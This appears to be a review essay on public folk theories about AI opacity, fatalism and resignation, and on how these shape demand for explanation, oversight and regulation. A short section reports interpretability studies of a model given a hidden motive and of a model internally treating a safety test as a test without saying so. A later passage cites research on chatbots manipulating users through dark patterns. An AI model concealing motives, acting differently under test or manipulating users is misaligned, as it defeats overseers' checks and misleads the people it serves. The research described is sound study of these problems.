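# Public beliefs about AI opacity and the demand for oversight and explanation

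## Opacity, folk theories and the demand for oversight

Algorithms and AI systems now help decide who gets credit, which job applicants an employer interviews and what people see on social media. Most people affected by these systems cannot follow how they produce their outputs, but form beliefs about it anyway. Researchers in law, psychology, political science and human-computer interaction have been collecting those beliefs for more than a decade. The beliefs matter to governments because support for AI regulation, trust in inspections and willingness to tolerate systems that nobody can explain may all depend on them.

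The central term is opacity. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow why it produced a given output, so the same scoring formula can be opaque to a customer but clear to the statistician who wrote it.

### A refused phone contract

The dispute behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist in such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her little more than that it gave certain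 socio-demographic data about her equal weight in the score. The Vienna court that later heard the case also saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score shown to CK indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

CK's most obvious obstacle was that the company kept its method secret, but she also lacked the training to understand it. The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert listed, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Few phone customers could make much use of this information. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would count as an explanation, because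 neither is concise and intelligible enough.

Complexity is a third source of opacity, though CK's case has relatively little of it. The expert thought that CK could check her score with the formula, the values and a year's worth of other scores from the same calculation. By contrast, nobody writes out the rules of a large machine-learning system. A training process adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and even experts may be unable to understand the result. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes this "complexity opacity" from the "proprietary opacity" of trade secrets, but notes that both leave people without reasons they can evaluate. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about the military, Wood and Rebera (2026) attribute much of the problem to size and speed.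 Even someone with the right training cannot go through that many weights and connections, and developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

Distinguishing these sources of opacity matters because they have different remedies. A court order can end secrecy. Teaching helps with a lack of training, and so does a competent intermediary like the Vienna court's expert. None of these helps much with complexity, which leaves further research or the choice of a simpler system. People who say that "nobody knows how these things work" rarely specify which kind of opacity they mean. The claim would be wrong about CK's credit score, because the company had a formula, but it is much closer to the truth about a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

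### What specialists can read inside a large model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. Specialists with access to a model can see all of these numbers and, as of late 2026, can interpret some of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a model turns a snapshot of internal activity into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original. In one test, researchers gave a model a hidden motive, which an automated auditor uncovered 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the details in the tool's text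 are often false even when the general theme is right, so they check its findings by other methods. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a different technique, which picks out a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that show concepts a model is using but not writing down. Complete understanding has meanwhile become a lower priority. Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more pragmatic problems, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey also worries that the easiest method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, will become less reliable because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

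The common belief that nobody can see anything inside AI systems is wrong, but it is roughly right that nobody can fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer. The suspicion that engineers know the reasons for a result and are withholding them is much more plausible for credit scores than for chatbots, although AI companies do keep many secrets about their data and models.

People also have weak grounds for expecting a chatbot's writing to reveal its reasons. In a test of whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found internal signs 16% of the time that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote that it was. Nobody can directly check this interpretation of the model's internal state. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test material to look more realistic, the signs became rarer,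 as one would expect if the tool used to find them were detecting something real.

Wood and Rebera are more pessimistic than this evidence warrants. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in principle, meaning that no human is in a position to understand core parts of them. But one of their grounds for this is that people may not yet know the relevant mathematics, which would not make understanding impossible. Their claim that these systems are opaque in practice, because there is too much to inspect and too little time, is stronger.

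### Folk theories, fatalism and misplaced confidence

People still form folk theories about opaque systems. A folk theory is an informal account that a non-expert uses to explain and predict how a system behaves. For example, someone who is refused a phone contract might decide that the computer marks down people who have moved house recently, and put off their next move because of it.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) identifies four definitions within human-computer interaction alone. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but one, which comes from anthropology, requires a causal explanation of the world, while another requires only non-authoritative ideas that circulate among non-professionals. The choice of definition affects what a study finds. Some social media users with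 minimal knowledge think of the algorithm as a mysterious influence on their feed, which is hardly a causal explanation. A strict definition would exclude these users, who may have the strongest sense that the system is beyond anyone's grasp.

That sense is the core of a fatalistic belief that no one who matters can understand, or can change, AI or algorithms. The two parts of this belief do not always go together. A government can ban a system that no official understands, and a company can understand its own scoring method while customers despair of getting it changed.

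An overconfident belief is a belief about how a system works that someone holds with more confidence than their knowledge warrants. Such a belief can still be true. The person who blames the house move, for example, may have guessed correctly without good grounds for being sure. A person can also be both overconfident and fatalistic, such as someone who is certain, based on a headline or two, that no expert has any idea how AI works. Measuring overconfidence therefore requires both each participant's self-rated knowledge, or how much they say they know about AI, and their tested knowledge, or how many factual questions about it they answer correctly.

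### Explanation, oversight and limits on use

People who dislike an opaque system can ask for different things, most of which are loosely called "regulation". CK asked the company to explain to her how it had used her data to reach its result. EU law entitles her to that explanation. The Court of Justice derived the right from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision they cannot understand. In its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggested that a suitable explanation could tell the person how much the outcome would have changed if her data had been different.

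Oversight means that someone outside a system, such as a regulator, an auditor or a human reviewer, checks and corrects it. The affected person does not need to understand the system, provided that somebody competent does. The Court relied on oversight to deal with trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would expose protected information must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. National law may not automatically deny the person access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

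CK's experience also shows why an explanation without oversight can be of little use. If the company did give her false information, she could not have discovered it from the information itself. The Vienna court reasoned that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give inaccurate ones and nobody could check.

A limit on use is a blunter request because it keeps a system out of certain decisions no matter how well people understand it. The GDPR also contains such a limit, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to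 human intervention and to contest the result.

These requests can partly substitute for one another. Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be infeasible and proposes alternatives: published principles about what a system is for and what it will not do, short plain-language letters giving reasons when the stakes are high, and a predictable way to get a review. A survey can find out whether ordinary people consider any of these an acceptable substitute only if it offers the options separately. If it asks whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, people who want an explanation and people who want a ban will both say yes.

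### Three predictions

The first prediction is that people who notice opacity ask for more explanation. One reason to expect this comes from Abiri, who argues that when people cannot tell why a system acted, even an accurate decision looks arbitrary to them, and they hesitate to accept the authority behind it as legitimate. The argument draws on research into how people respond to authorities in general, so it may not apply to credit scores. People could notice the opacity and not mind, because the system gives them what they want. They could also respond by asking for a ban instead of an explanation, which would not confirm the prediction.

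Fatalism about AI may reduce demand, because people see no point in asking for what nobody can deliver, or it may shift demand toward the state, because people who feel helpless want somebody stronger to step in. This prediction is nearly impossible to refute unless different requests are measured separately, since either a fall or a rise in overall demand would fit it. If fatalism silences people, fatalists should ask for less of everything. If it redirects them, they should show little interest in explanations for themselves but support regulators and prohibitions at least as much as anyone else does. The effect probably also depends on whether people think AI cannot be understood or cannot be changed. The first belief is a decent argument for restricting AI, whereas the second gives people no obvious reason to ask for anything. People who ask for nothing may also be resigned, meaning that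 they want control over a system but believe it is already lost.

Finally, false confidence should lower demand. People who believe they already know why the feed showed them an advert have no reason to ask, and they may see no need for oversight either. But the effect may depend on what they believe. Someone who is wrongly certain that a company has rigged its algorithm against people like them may want more oversight than someone who admits to having no idea how it works.

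### What each kind of study can show

Interviews are the best way to learn what people believe in their own words, including beliefs researchers would not have thought to ask about. But they involve few people, so they cannot show how common a belief is, and a persistent interviewer may prompt someone to invent a theory on the spot. Surveys can measure how common a belief is and whether those who hold it also favour regulation. They do not easily show that the belief causes the preference, since both may come from something else, such as general distrust of large companies. Survey respondents also give up nothing by agreeing that AI should be safe, explainable and strictly supervised.

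Experiments test for cause by randomly assigning people to different conditions, such as a decision with an explanation and the same decision without one. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them when they have to make trade-offs. Most of these choices are hypothetical, so someone judging a loan algorithm, for example, doesn't risk being refused a loan. Citizens' juries work on a smaller scale. Members of the public hear from experts, question them and deliberate, often over several days, before making recommendations. A jury can show what people want once they have learned something about the subject, but the result depends heavily on which experts are chosen, and jurors who have spent days on AI are no longer typical of the public.

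DeVito and colleagues noted that researchers had elicited folk theories through interviews, surveys and the analysis of public tweets, with little open discussion of how the choice of method affected the findings. They also pointed out that researchers cannot say a folk theory is mistaken unless they know how the system really works, and that researchers outside the company usually have no more access to this information than the people they interview.

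## How people say algorithms work in interviews

Early research on social media feeds found that many users had no theory of how the algorithm worked because they did not know it existed. In the mid-2010s, Eslami and colleagues studied users of Facebook's News Feed, where software chooses and orders the posts each person sees. Ridley's *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* reports that 62% of them did not know about any algorithm when the study began and thought that users had full control. Even after the researchers had described the algorithm to them, 12% believed the feed was completely random.

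Of Ridley's own 19 participants, all users of the music service Spotify, eleven thought that algorithms alone chose their recommendations, seven thought, correctly, that people also played a small part, and one didn't know. Ridley compares such beliefs using DeVito's later work, which ranks folk theories by complexity. At the bottom, people know only that an algorithm exists and has effects. Further up, they can name some of the signals it uses, such as skipped songs, and at the top they have some idea of how the signals combine.

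### Turning answers into theories

Few people state a complete theory when a researcher asks how an algorithm works, so researchers usually have to assemble one from fragments. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) first collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then combined the metaphors into a few underlying theories using a second sample of 1,547 people and factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. They repeated the analysis on 1,597 more people. A theory found this way is a pattern across many people's answers, so perhaps nobody in the sample would have put it that way.

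A German research team started with conversations instead. It interviewed 30 internet users in person, combining open questions with sorting tasks about how far algorithms affected their own internet use and other people's. The team identified five theories in the interviews:

- **Economic orientation:** algorithms serve the commercial interests of the companies that run them.
- **Personal interaction:** algorithms respond to what the user has done before.
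- **Popularity:** algorithms favour what many other people choose.
- **Categorization:** algorithms sort users into groups and treat them accordingly.
- **Algorithmic thinking:** algorithms can in some sense think, which the team considered an inaccurate view of their capabilities.

The researchers then wrote 19 statements to illustrate the theories, keeping close to the interviewees' own explanations. They asked 331 people from a commercial online panel about these statements, using quotas for age, gender and education so that the sample resembled the German population. The first four theories were common among the respondents, but the algorithmic thinking theory was not. The researchers suggested that this was because it rests on inaccurate assumptions. That is an odd explanation, since many inaccurate beliefs are popular. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and more people might endorse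 the theory now that they can hold a conversation with software.

Agreeing with a statement is also weaker evidence of a belief than coming up with it unaided. Someone who has never thought about the subject can readily agree that algorithms favour popular content. The same person can agree with the other theories too, since an algorithm could track a user's clicks, sort users into groups and make money for its owner, so the survey does not divide Germans into five separate groups by belief.

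Ytre-Arne and Moe (2021) studied a different question in *Folk theories of algorithms*, namely what people see as the good and bad consequences of algorithms. They analysed written answers from a representative survey of Norwegians in 2019 and also found five theories, in which algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. Only the last has an obvious counterpart in the German list. A person who calls algorithms reductive is complaining about their effects, not explaining how they work, but such complaints may be a better guide to what people want from government than beliefs about mechanisms. The main emotion in the answers was irritation rather than resignation, and Ytre-Arne and Moe thought it had a small but significant potential to inspire political action.

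Written answers make large samples possible. *What is an algorithm?*, for example, compares what 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States associate with the word. Interviewers can ask people what they meant, but their questions can prompt the answers. Ridley lists seven folk theories of Spotify, including that it "empathizes", meaning that it picks up on users' feelings. The evidence that users believe this is fairly weak. About six of the 19 participants rated their feelings while listening as an important influence on recommendations, but the questionnaire had offered feelings as one of 22 possible influences. In the interviews, one user supported the theory by saying "Yeah, I think so", which sounds like a reply to a suggestion. The user who said "I'm feeding it, it feeds me" was much more clearly describing a theory of their own.

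### Looking at one's own advertising profile

People usually have to guess what a system has concluded about them. Facebook, however, listed the interests and categories it had inferred about each user for advertisers, deep in its settings. In November 2019, researchers had 292 American users look at these lists. Only 21% had opened the list of interests before, and 13% the list of categories.

Many respondents attributed the data Facebook held to their own behaviour. One answered "Whatever I choose to let it have". Others thought Facebook drew on their purchases elsewhere or on what their friends posted, and one was convinced it listened through the phone, because adverts had followed private conversations. Only ten people mentioned algorithms. Nobody mentioned Instagram or WhatsApp, which Facebook also owned. The researchers concluded that users generally lacked a picture of the whole system,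 but conceded that the online survey's time limits and wording might have discouraged longer answers.

Mistakes tended to reassure people. About 48% thought their categories described them accurately and 28% thought they did not, and some of those with wrong categories found them funny. Participants showed more concern when Facebook had got them right. The researchers call a common reaction "algorithmic disillusionment", meaning that people discovered algorithms were less powerful and more fallible than they had thought. However, Facebook chose what to put on the lists, so participants who were surprised by how little it knew may have seen only what it was willing to show. Errors in advertising also usually do little harm, and people might be less amused by one that led a bank to refuse them a loan, but the researchers did not test this.

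### Theories behind the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars get much faster feedback on their theories than Facebook users do. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of cars that can steer and control their own speed while the driver stays ready to take over. Most of the owners' theories were about what the car can detect. One driver said his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not detect the road beyond. Another had watched his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A third had concluded that the car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones.

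Some drivers had opposite theories. One thought that the car stopped in cities because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had driven long empty roads in Montana and North Dakota, thought that the system needed constant input to keep going. Both might have correctly noticed where the system works poorly but misunderstood the cause. The drivers had most trouble explaining "phantom braking", when a car brakes suddenly for no apparent reason. One guessed that the camera was picking up an optical illusion, and another blamed the shadows of overpasses.

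*Making Sense of Algorithm* (2025) argues that ideas like these are not misconceptions, because they are the fullest understanding users can form from their experience. This is a reasonable defence of the people who hold them, but a driver's best available theory can still be false, and a false theory may lead drivers to rely on the car where they shouldn't.

The drivers mostly adapted by taking over at complicated junctions, keeping the automation off near crowds, and adjusting how aggressively the car drove. Several also had clear ideas about what the manufacturer should improve. One wanted a better display of what the car was doing during a lane change, and another wanted the car to be less cautious on left turns across traffic. Only one driver described regularly using a built-in button to report problems. His car eventually got better at handling the gravel road to his home, but he could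 not tell whether his reports had contributed.

Perry and Ammari conclude that drivers should become partners in governing these systems, with explanations of the car's decisions, channels for feedback and a way to see what happens to other drivers. The drivers they quote ask only for clearer displays and cars that drive better. The researchers also overstate how isolated the drivers were. They write that no participant knew whether others had similar problems, but one said she had read about the system disengaging just before accidents "for a lot of people". Twelve of the 16 participants drove Teslas and 13 were men, so other drivers may hold different theories.

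### Systems that seem to explain themselves

Unlike a Facebook feed, which explains little about itself, a chatbot will explain almost anything, including its own answers. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. Nine thought its responses explained somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when it worked through a problem in steps or cited sources. Three strongly disagreed, including one who said that developers had trained ChatGPT to produce "answers that look like an explanation" because users find them useful.

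The sceptics had the better argument, because a worked solution can show that an answer is correct without showing how the model arrived at it. Kim and colleagues thought that the mistake was particularly common among people who knew little about the technology. Their data support this only weakly, because about half of the nine counted as having high knowledge.

The folk theory in this case is about the explanation itself. People who think ChatGPT has already explained how it reached an answer may not ask for a better explanation. Some chatbots now also display a stream of "thinking" before they answer. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who could inspect and edit a model's reasoning felt more confident and more in control, though they could feel this way even if the displayed reasoning didn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

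People also carry over theories from older technology. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, had 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students most often thought of it as a search engine that summarised what it found. This was close to the truth, since Copilot based its answers on results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. But Copilot encouraged this view by displaying messages saying that it was searching, and so did the interviewers by asking why it had chosen particular websites, a question they took from earlier research on web search.

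The students widely agreed that Copilot chose information by popularity, but follow-up questions revealed at least five versions of this belief. Some meant the top search results, while others meant the websites with the most clicks, the claims that appeared most often across sources, the answers earlier users had liked, or places near one another. Students holding any of these versions could have agreed with a survey statement that algorithms favour what is popular.

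Citations made the students trust the answers more, even when they did not open them. One student who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme opened a link that looked like a health service source. It led to a page about training people to talk to someone in distress, in which "thyme" was part of an acronym. The student first decided that the answer must still be correct because it sounded logical, then began to wonder. None of the 20 students asked Copilot how it produced its answers. They may have lacked curiosity, but they were also busy with set tasks, and the interviewers had declined to answer questions about how it worked.

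The 20 students interviewed all saw Copilot as AI, but they generally used "algorithm" for whatever chose their videos on TikTok, and many were puzzled when the interviewer asked how social media might use AI. If the wider public makes the same distinction, a poll about regulating AI may mostly measure opinions of chatbots. However, the students were a narrow group, as 17 were women and their average age was 25. Their version of Copilot also ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

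In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied where people think their personal data goes. They had 21 people try to book a hotel through Google's Gemini, using Google's own hotel service, and through ChatGPT, using the travel company Expedia, and then draw the route their data took. The drawings and interviews revealed four models of the chatbot's role, including one in which it simply represents its parent company. Participants had simpler and more consistent models of the ChatGPT setup, and they trusted it more, although it involved an additional company. Wang and colleagues attribute the greater trust to the simpler models, but interviews with 21 people cannot establish that. Google and OpenAI differ in many other ways that affect trust, and the participants booked with made-up personal details, so they had nothing of their own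 at stake.

### From a theory to a remedy

If folk theories affect what people want from government, they probably do so partly by shaping who or what people hold responsible. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) comes closest to showing this for chatbots. It examines how users explain "dark patterns", or chatbot behaviour that manipulates them. In many explanations, users attributed human-like reasoning to a system they also knew to be statistical. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Whom people blame does not establish what remedy they want, so the table lists the remedy that would make sense given each belief and whether participants asked for it or tried it themselves.

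| Belief | Remedy that would make sense | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The company shows whatever makes it money | Rules on firms, such as clear labels on paid results | Inferred. Some Copilot users suspected paid placement but did not call for rules |
| My own clicks or prompts produce the result | New habits or better prompts | Stated. Some Facebook users planned to leave fewer traces, and Copilot users blamed their own prompts |
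| Popular content wins | Checking other sources, or a way to turn popularity ranking off | Partly stated. Copilot users said they would check important answers, often with a search engine |
| The system puts me in a category | A right to see and correct the category | Partly stated. Some Facebook users planned to delete theirs, but did not ask for a legal right |
| The system thinks or understands feelings | Explaining oneself to it more fully | Partly stated. Some Copilot users wrote prompts as if to a person |
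| The company hides how the system works | Disclosure, or inspection by an outsider | Inferred from what Spotify users told Ridley |
| The car cannot see certain things | Taking the wheel, and a technical fix | Stated by the drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed |

Participants mostly suggested remedies they could carry out alone, and researchers inferred almost all of the remedies that need a government. This doesn't show that people don't want regulation, because the interviewers mainly asked how they used a product, and few people bring up legislation in that context. The German team did ask its 30 interviewees about their regulatory preferences, but left the answers out of its account of the five theories.

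Even people who think that a company arranges results for profit may not support rules on companies. When Copilot cited Microsoft's own pages, one student who held this theory remarked, "that's just basic business". Several of Ridley's interviewees likewise saw the harvesting of their data as part of a bargain for good recommendations. To want a rule against something, people have to believe both that it happens and that it is wrong. They also need some hope that a remedy would work. One Spotify user, who called the system a "giant black box", added that "there's nothing I can do about it either".

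## The belief that algorithms cannot be known or changed

The Spotify user's complaint about a black box was about a lack of knowledge, while "nothing I can do" describes a lack of power. Comments that sound helpless can reflect at least three beliefs: that nobody can understand these systems, that the speaker cannot understand them, and that nothing the speaker does will change them.

People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. Someone who cannot explain how a car engine works usually assumes that a mechanic can. An engineer may know exactly how online advertising works and still be unable to escape it. Someone who believes that nothing they do will change a system may still think a government could change it, so this belief is weaker than fatalism.

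### Wanting control without having it

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information digital organisations have about them but feel unable to. The definition concerns personal data rather than algorithms, although the data largely determine what an algorithm does to a person.

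Turow and Draper had been measuring resignation since 2015, when *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, which they wrote with Hennessy, asked American internet users whether they agreed with two statements. One was that they wanted a say in what marketers found out about them online, and the other was that they had come to accept having little control over it. Interviewers mixed these with other statements so that respondents wouldn't notice the connection, and anyone who agreed with both counted as resigned. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with a survey from August and September 2022.

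| | 2015 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,506 adult internet users, by telephone | 2,014 adult internet users, nearly all online |
| Want control | 84% | 91% |
| Have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Agree with both (resigned) | 58% | 74% |
| Resigned, and think companies' knowledge can hurt them | 41% | 62% |
| Call regulation by Congress urgent | Not among the topics reported | 79% |

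*Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, a summary from Turow's own school, the Annenberg School for Communication, describes the rise from 58% to 74% as a large uptick in resignation. Some of the rise may come from changes in method. The wording of the second statement changed from "come to accept" in 2015 to "come to believe" in 2022, and a person who resents marketers' power might believe they have little control but refuse to say they accept it. The researchers also moved from telephone interviews to a mostly online questionnaire.

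A more basic weakness is that, in practice, the measure counts people who feel they have little control. Nearly everyone wants control, so about 72% of people would have agreed with both statements in 2022 even if their answers to the two had been unrelated. The actual figure was 74%. Feeling that one has little control is a fairly accurate view of most people's position, and people can feel this way without having given up.

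Other answers from 2022 suggest that many of these people had not given up. Only 46% agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data. Since 74% counted as resigned, more than a third of the resigned must not have agreed. On a statement close to "I cannot understand," 60% agreed that they did not understand how digital marketers learn about them, and 87% said they would like to understand how marketers use the information. No statement covered whether anybody understands these systems, so the survey measured two of the three beliefs.

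### Who is resigned, and how they behave

Ignorance does not explain resignation, since people who did better on a 2015 true-or-false test about marketing practices and the law were more likely to be resigned. This fits Draper and Turow's view that resignation is a rational response to corporate surveillance. Someone who knows that deleting cookies often fails to stop tracking has more reason to give up than someone who thinks it works. The link with knowledge looked weaker in 2022, when the published percentages imply that about 77% of those who passed that year's test were resigned, compared with about 74% of those who failed. More educated people were still more likely to be resigned, at 84% of those with more than a bachelor's degree and 70% of those with no more than a high school education.

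Draper and Turow also argue that routine corporate practices encourage people to feel helpless. In the Policy & Internet interview *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*, Draper says that settings create an illusion of control when they let users decide who sees a photo but give them little say over the data attached to it. The example fits a theory of resignation poorly, because someone who feels in control is not resigned. But the political effect could be similar, because users who think privacy depends on choosing the right settings may blame themselves or each other when something goes wrong, and never think of asking for a law.

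Whether resigned people behave differently from others is less clear. Both surveys included a question about whether people would let their supermarket collect data on their grocery purchases in return for discounts. In 2015, resignation was not statistically related to accepting. Judging by the 2022 percentages, about half of resigned people accepted, compared with about a third of the rest. Turow and colleagues conclude that people who hand over their data are far more likely to do so because they are resigned than because they believe in trade-offs. However, 81% of those who accepted were resigned and 50% believed in trade-offs, so at least 31% were both, and the survey cannot show which attitude led them to accept.

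### What the resigned wanted from Congress

In the 2022 survey, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, including 53% who called it very urgent, while 6% said it was not at all urgent. The published results don't give separate figures for resigned people, but if 74% of the sample were resigned and 79% thought regulation was urgent, at least 53% must be in both groups. So at least seven in ten resigned people thought regulation was urgent.

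This is good evidence against the idea that resigned Americans have mostly stopped wanting anything from government, but it is not evidence that resignation increases demand for regulation. The share of resigned people who called regulation urgent could be as low as 72%, if everyone else did, or as high as 100%, if only about a fifth of the others did. The real figures lie somewhere in between, so resigned people could be either more or less likely than others to call regulation urgent.

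The question was also easy to agree with. Respondents said how urgent regulation was, which assumes that there should be some, and the question mentioned no costs.

### Surveillance without an alternative

Researchers in Britain found that people were uneasy about state surveillance but did not act on their unease. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. The British public reacted rather quietly. To find out why, Dencik and Cable (2017) held ten focus groups with 52 people in total for *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*. They also interviewed 11 political activists, most of whom campaigned on subjects other than surveillance, such as the environment or workers' rights.

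Dencik and Cable call it "surveillance realism" when people feel uneasy about data collection but treat it as normal and struggle to imagine society without it. They adapted the term from Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense, even among people who see capitalism's injustices, that it is the only workable system. One young man in a focus group said of surveillance, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess." A young Muslim woman had been scared to search for ISIS online in case someone misread her reasons. Participants mostly responded to surveillance by being careful about what they wrote and adjusting their privacy settings.

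The activists believed they could not understand or change surveillance themselves, but they assumed that specialists in digital rights had the necessary skills and left the issue to them. They thought the state's powers should be reduced, but they found the task overwhelming and had few resources to spare for it.

Dencik and Cable interpret the muted reaction as resignation rather than consent, but their transcripts suggest that some of it may have been approval. Participants often thought surveillance was justified against terrorism or crime, and one member of the retired group said the government had "got to be on their toes". The focus groups were not meant to be statistically representative of the British population, so they cannot show how common either attitude was.

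*The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, a shorter essay with the same title from Cardiff University's journalism school (JOMEC), goes further and describes a "disposition of defeat" in which people no longer ask the state to answer to them. If that is right, resignation reduces demands on government. But a case where resignation increases those demands would be hard to find in Britain after Snowden, because the state was doing the surveillance. People who felt helpless against its intelligence agencies had to ask the government to restrain itself, which is different from asking it to protect them from a company.

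Research on privacy cynicism makes finer distinctions. *Privacy cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) proposed the concept to help explain why people who worry about privacy do so little to protect it. A later chapter, *Privacy Cynicism* (Ranzini, Lutz and Hoffmann), describes it as a way of coping mentally with a complicated situation, and divides it into mistrust, powerlessness, uncertainty and resignation. Uncertainty is close to "I cannot understand". Separating powerlessness from resignation allows for people who doubt that they can keep their data from a company but try anyway. The American measure would count them as resigned. Such people may be common, since German internet users in a study by the same three researchers did not consider privacy protection entirely futile, according to the summary in *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021).

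### Powerful beyond explanation

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) address the remaining belief, that nobody can understand these systems. They study how researchers, companies and journalists talk about deep learning, the type of machine learning behind today's chatbots. They use "enchanted determinism" to mean talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond current science, yet extraordinarily accurate at detecting the truth about people.

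Campolo and Crawford start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea that modern people believe they could in principle master anything by calculation. Deep learning complicates this idea because it consists of calculation and often works very well, yet its makers cannot fully explain why. Some of them have compared their field to magic or alchemy. Campolo and Crawford argue that accuracy then takes the place of explanation, and that the mystery protects the makers because they can respond to any harm by saying they could not have known.

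One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is a 2018 study in which two Stanford researchers used deep learning to infer sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The system was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. The researchers suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the high accuracy had replaced any real explanation of what the system was detecting, and had drawn attention away from whether anyone should build such a system.

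Campolo and Crawford are right that mystery is a poor excuse. Even if nobody knows why a model produced a result, people can find out who chose the training data, who decided to use the model and what tests they ran first. But Campolo and Crawford do not show that the excuse works, because they rely on case studies and quotations and have no data on whether courts, regulators or the public blame companies less when a system seems inexplicable. The claim that nobody understands a system could just as easily persuade people to keep it out of hospitals. Many of the researchers they quote were also candidly admitting ignorance, which is better than pretending to understand. An experiment could test the argument by describing the same harm to all participants, telling only half of them that nobody can explain the system, and asking whom they blame.

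*Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. Campolo and Crawford are more careful about motives, noting that critics of AI also talk about magic and that marketing alone doesn't explain such talk.

### Fatalism in recent AI surveys

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover attitudes similar to fatalism about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses seven-point scales to measure how predictable people think AI's consequences for society are and whether they think AI requires regulation. Such data can show whether people who find AI unpredictable favor regulation more strongly. But they don't directly measure fatalism, since a person who thinks nobody knows what AI will do may want to stop it for that reason, and another may think its effects are predictable but unstoppable.

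*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses trust and perceived risk to predict whether Americans support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Its predictors don't include a belief that AI is inevitable. Among people who distrust AI companies, a model like this can't distinguish those who think nothing can stop the companies from those who expect a ban to work.

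People can expect AI to cause harm and still think the harm avoidable, so pessimism does not show that they believe AI cannot be changed. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. People can also expect superhuman AI soon without accepting it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about half of respondents expected it within five years.

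A direct measure would ask people whether anyone could stop or redirect AI if they wanted to, and it would have to ask about more than opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that the public broadly favours strong rules on AI but ranks the issue low among its concerns, and that elites and institutions mostly determine policy in such cases. Fatalism could contribute to this pattern, since people who see no chance of success might support rules in a poll and do nothing else, but so could ordinary worry about prices or healthcare.

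### Passive, or asking more of the state?

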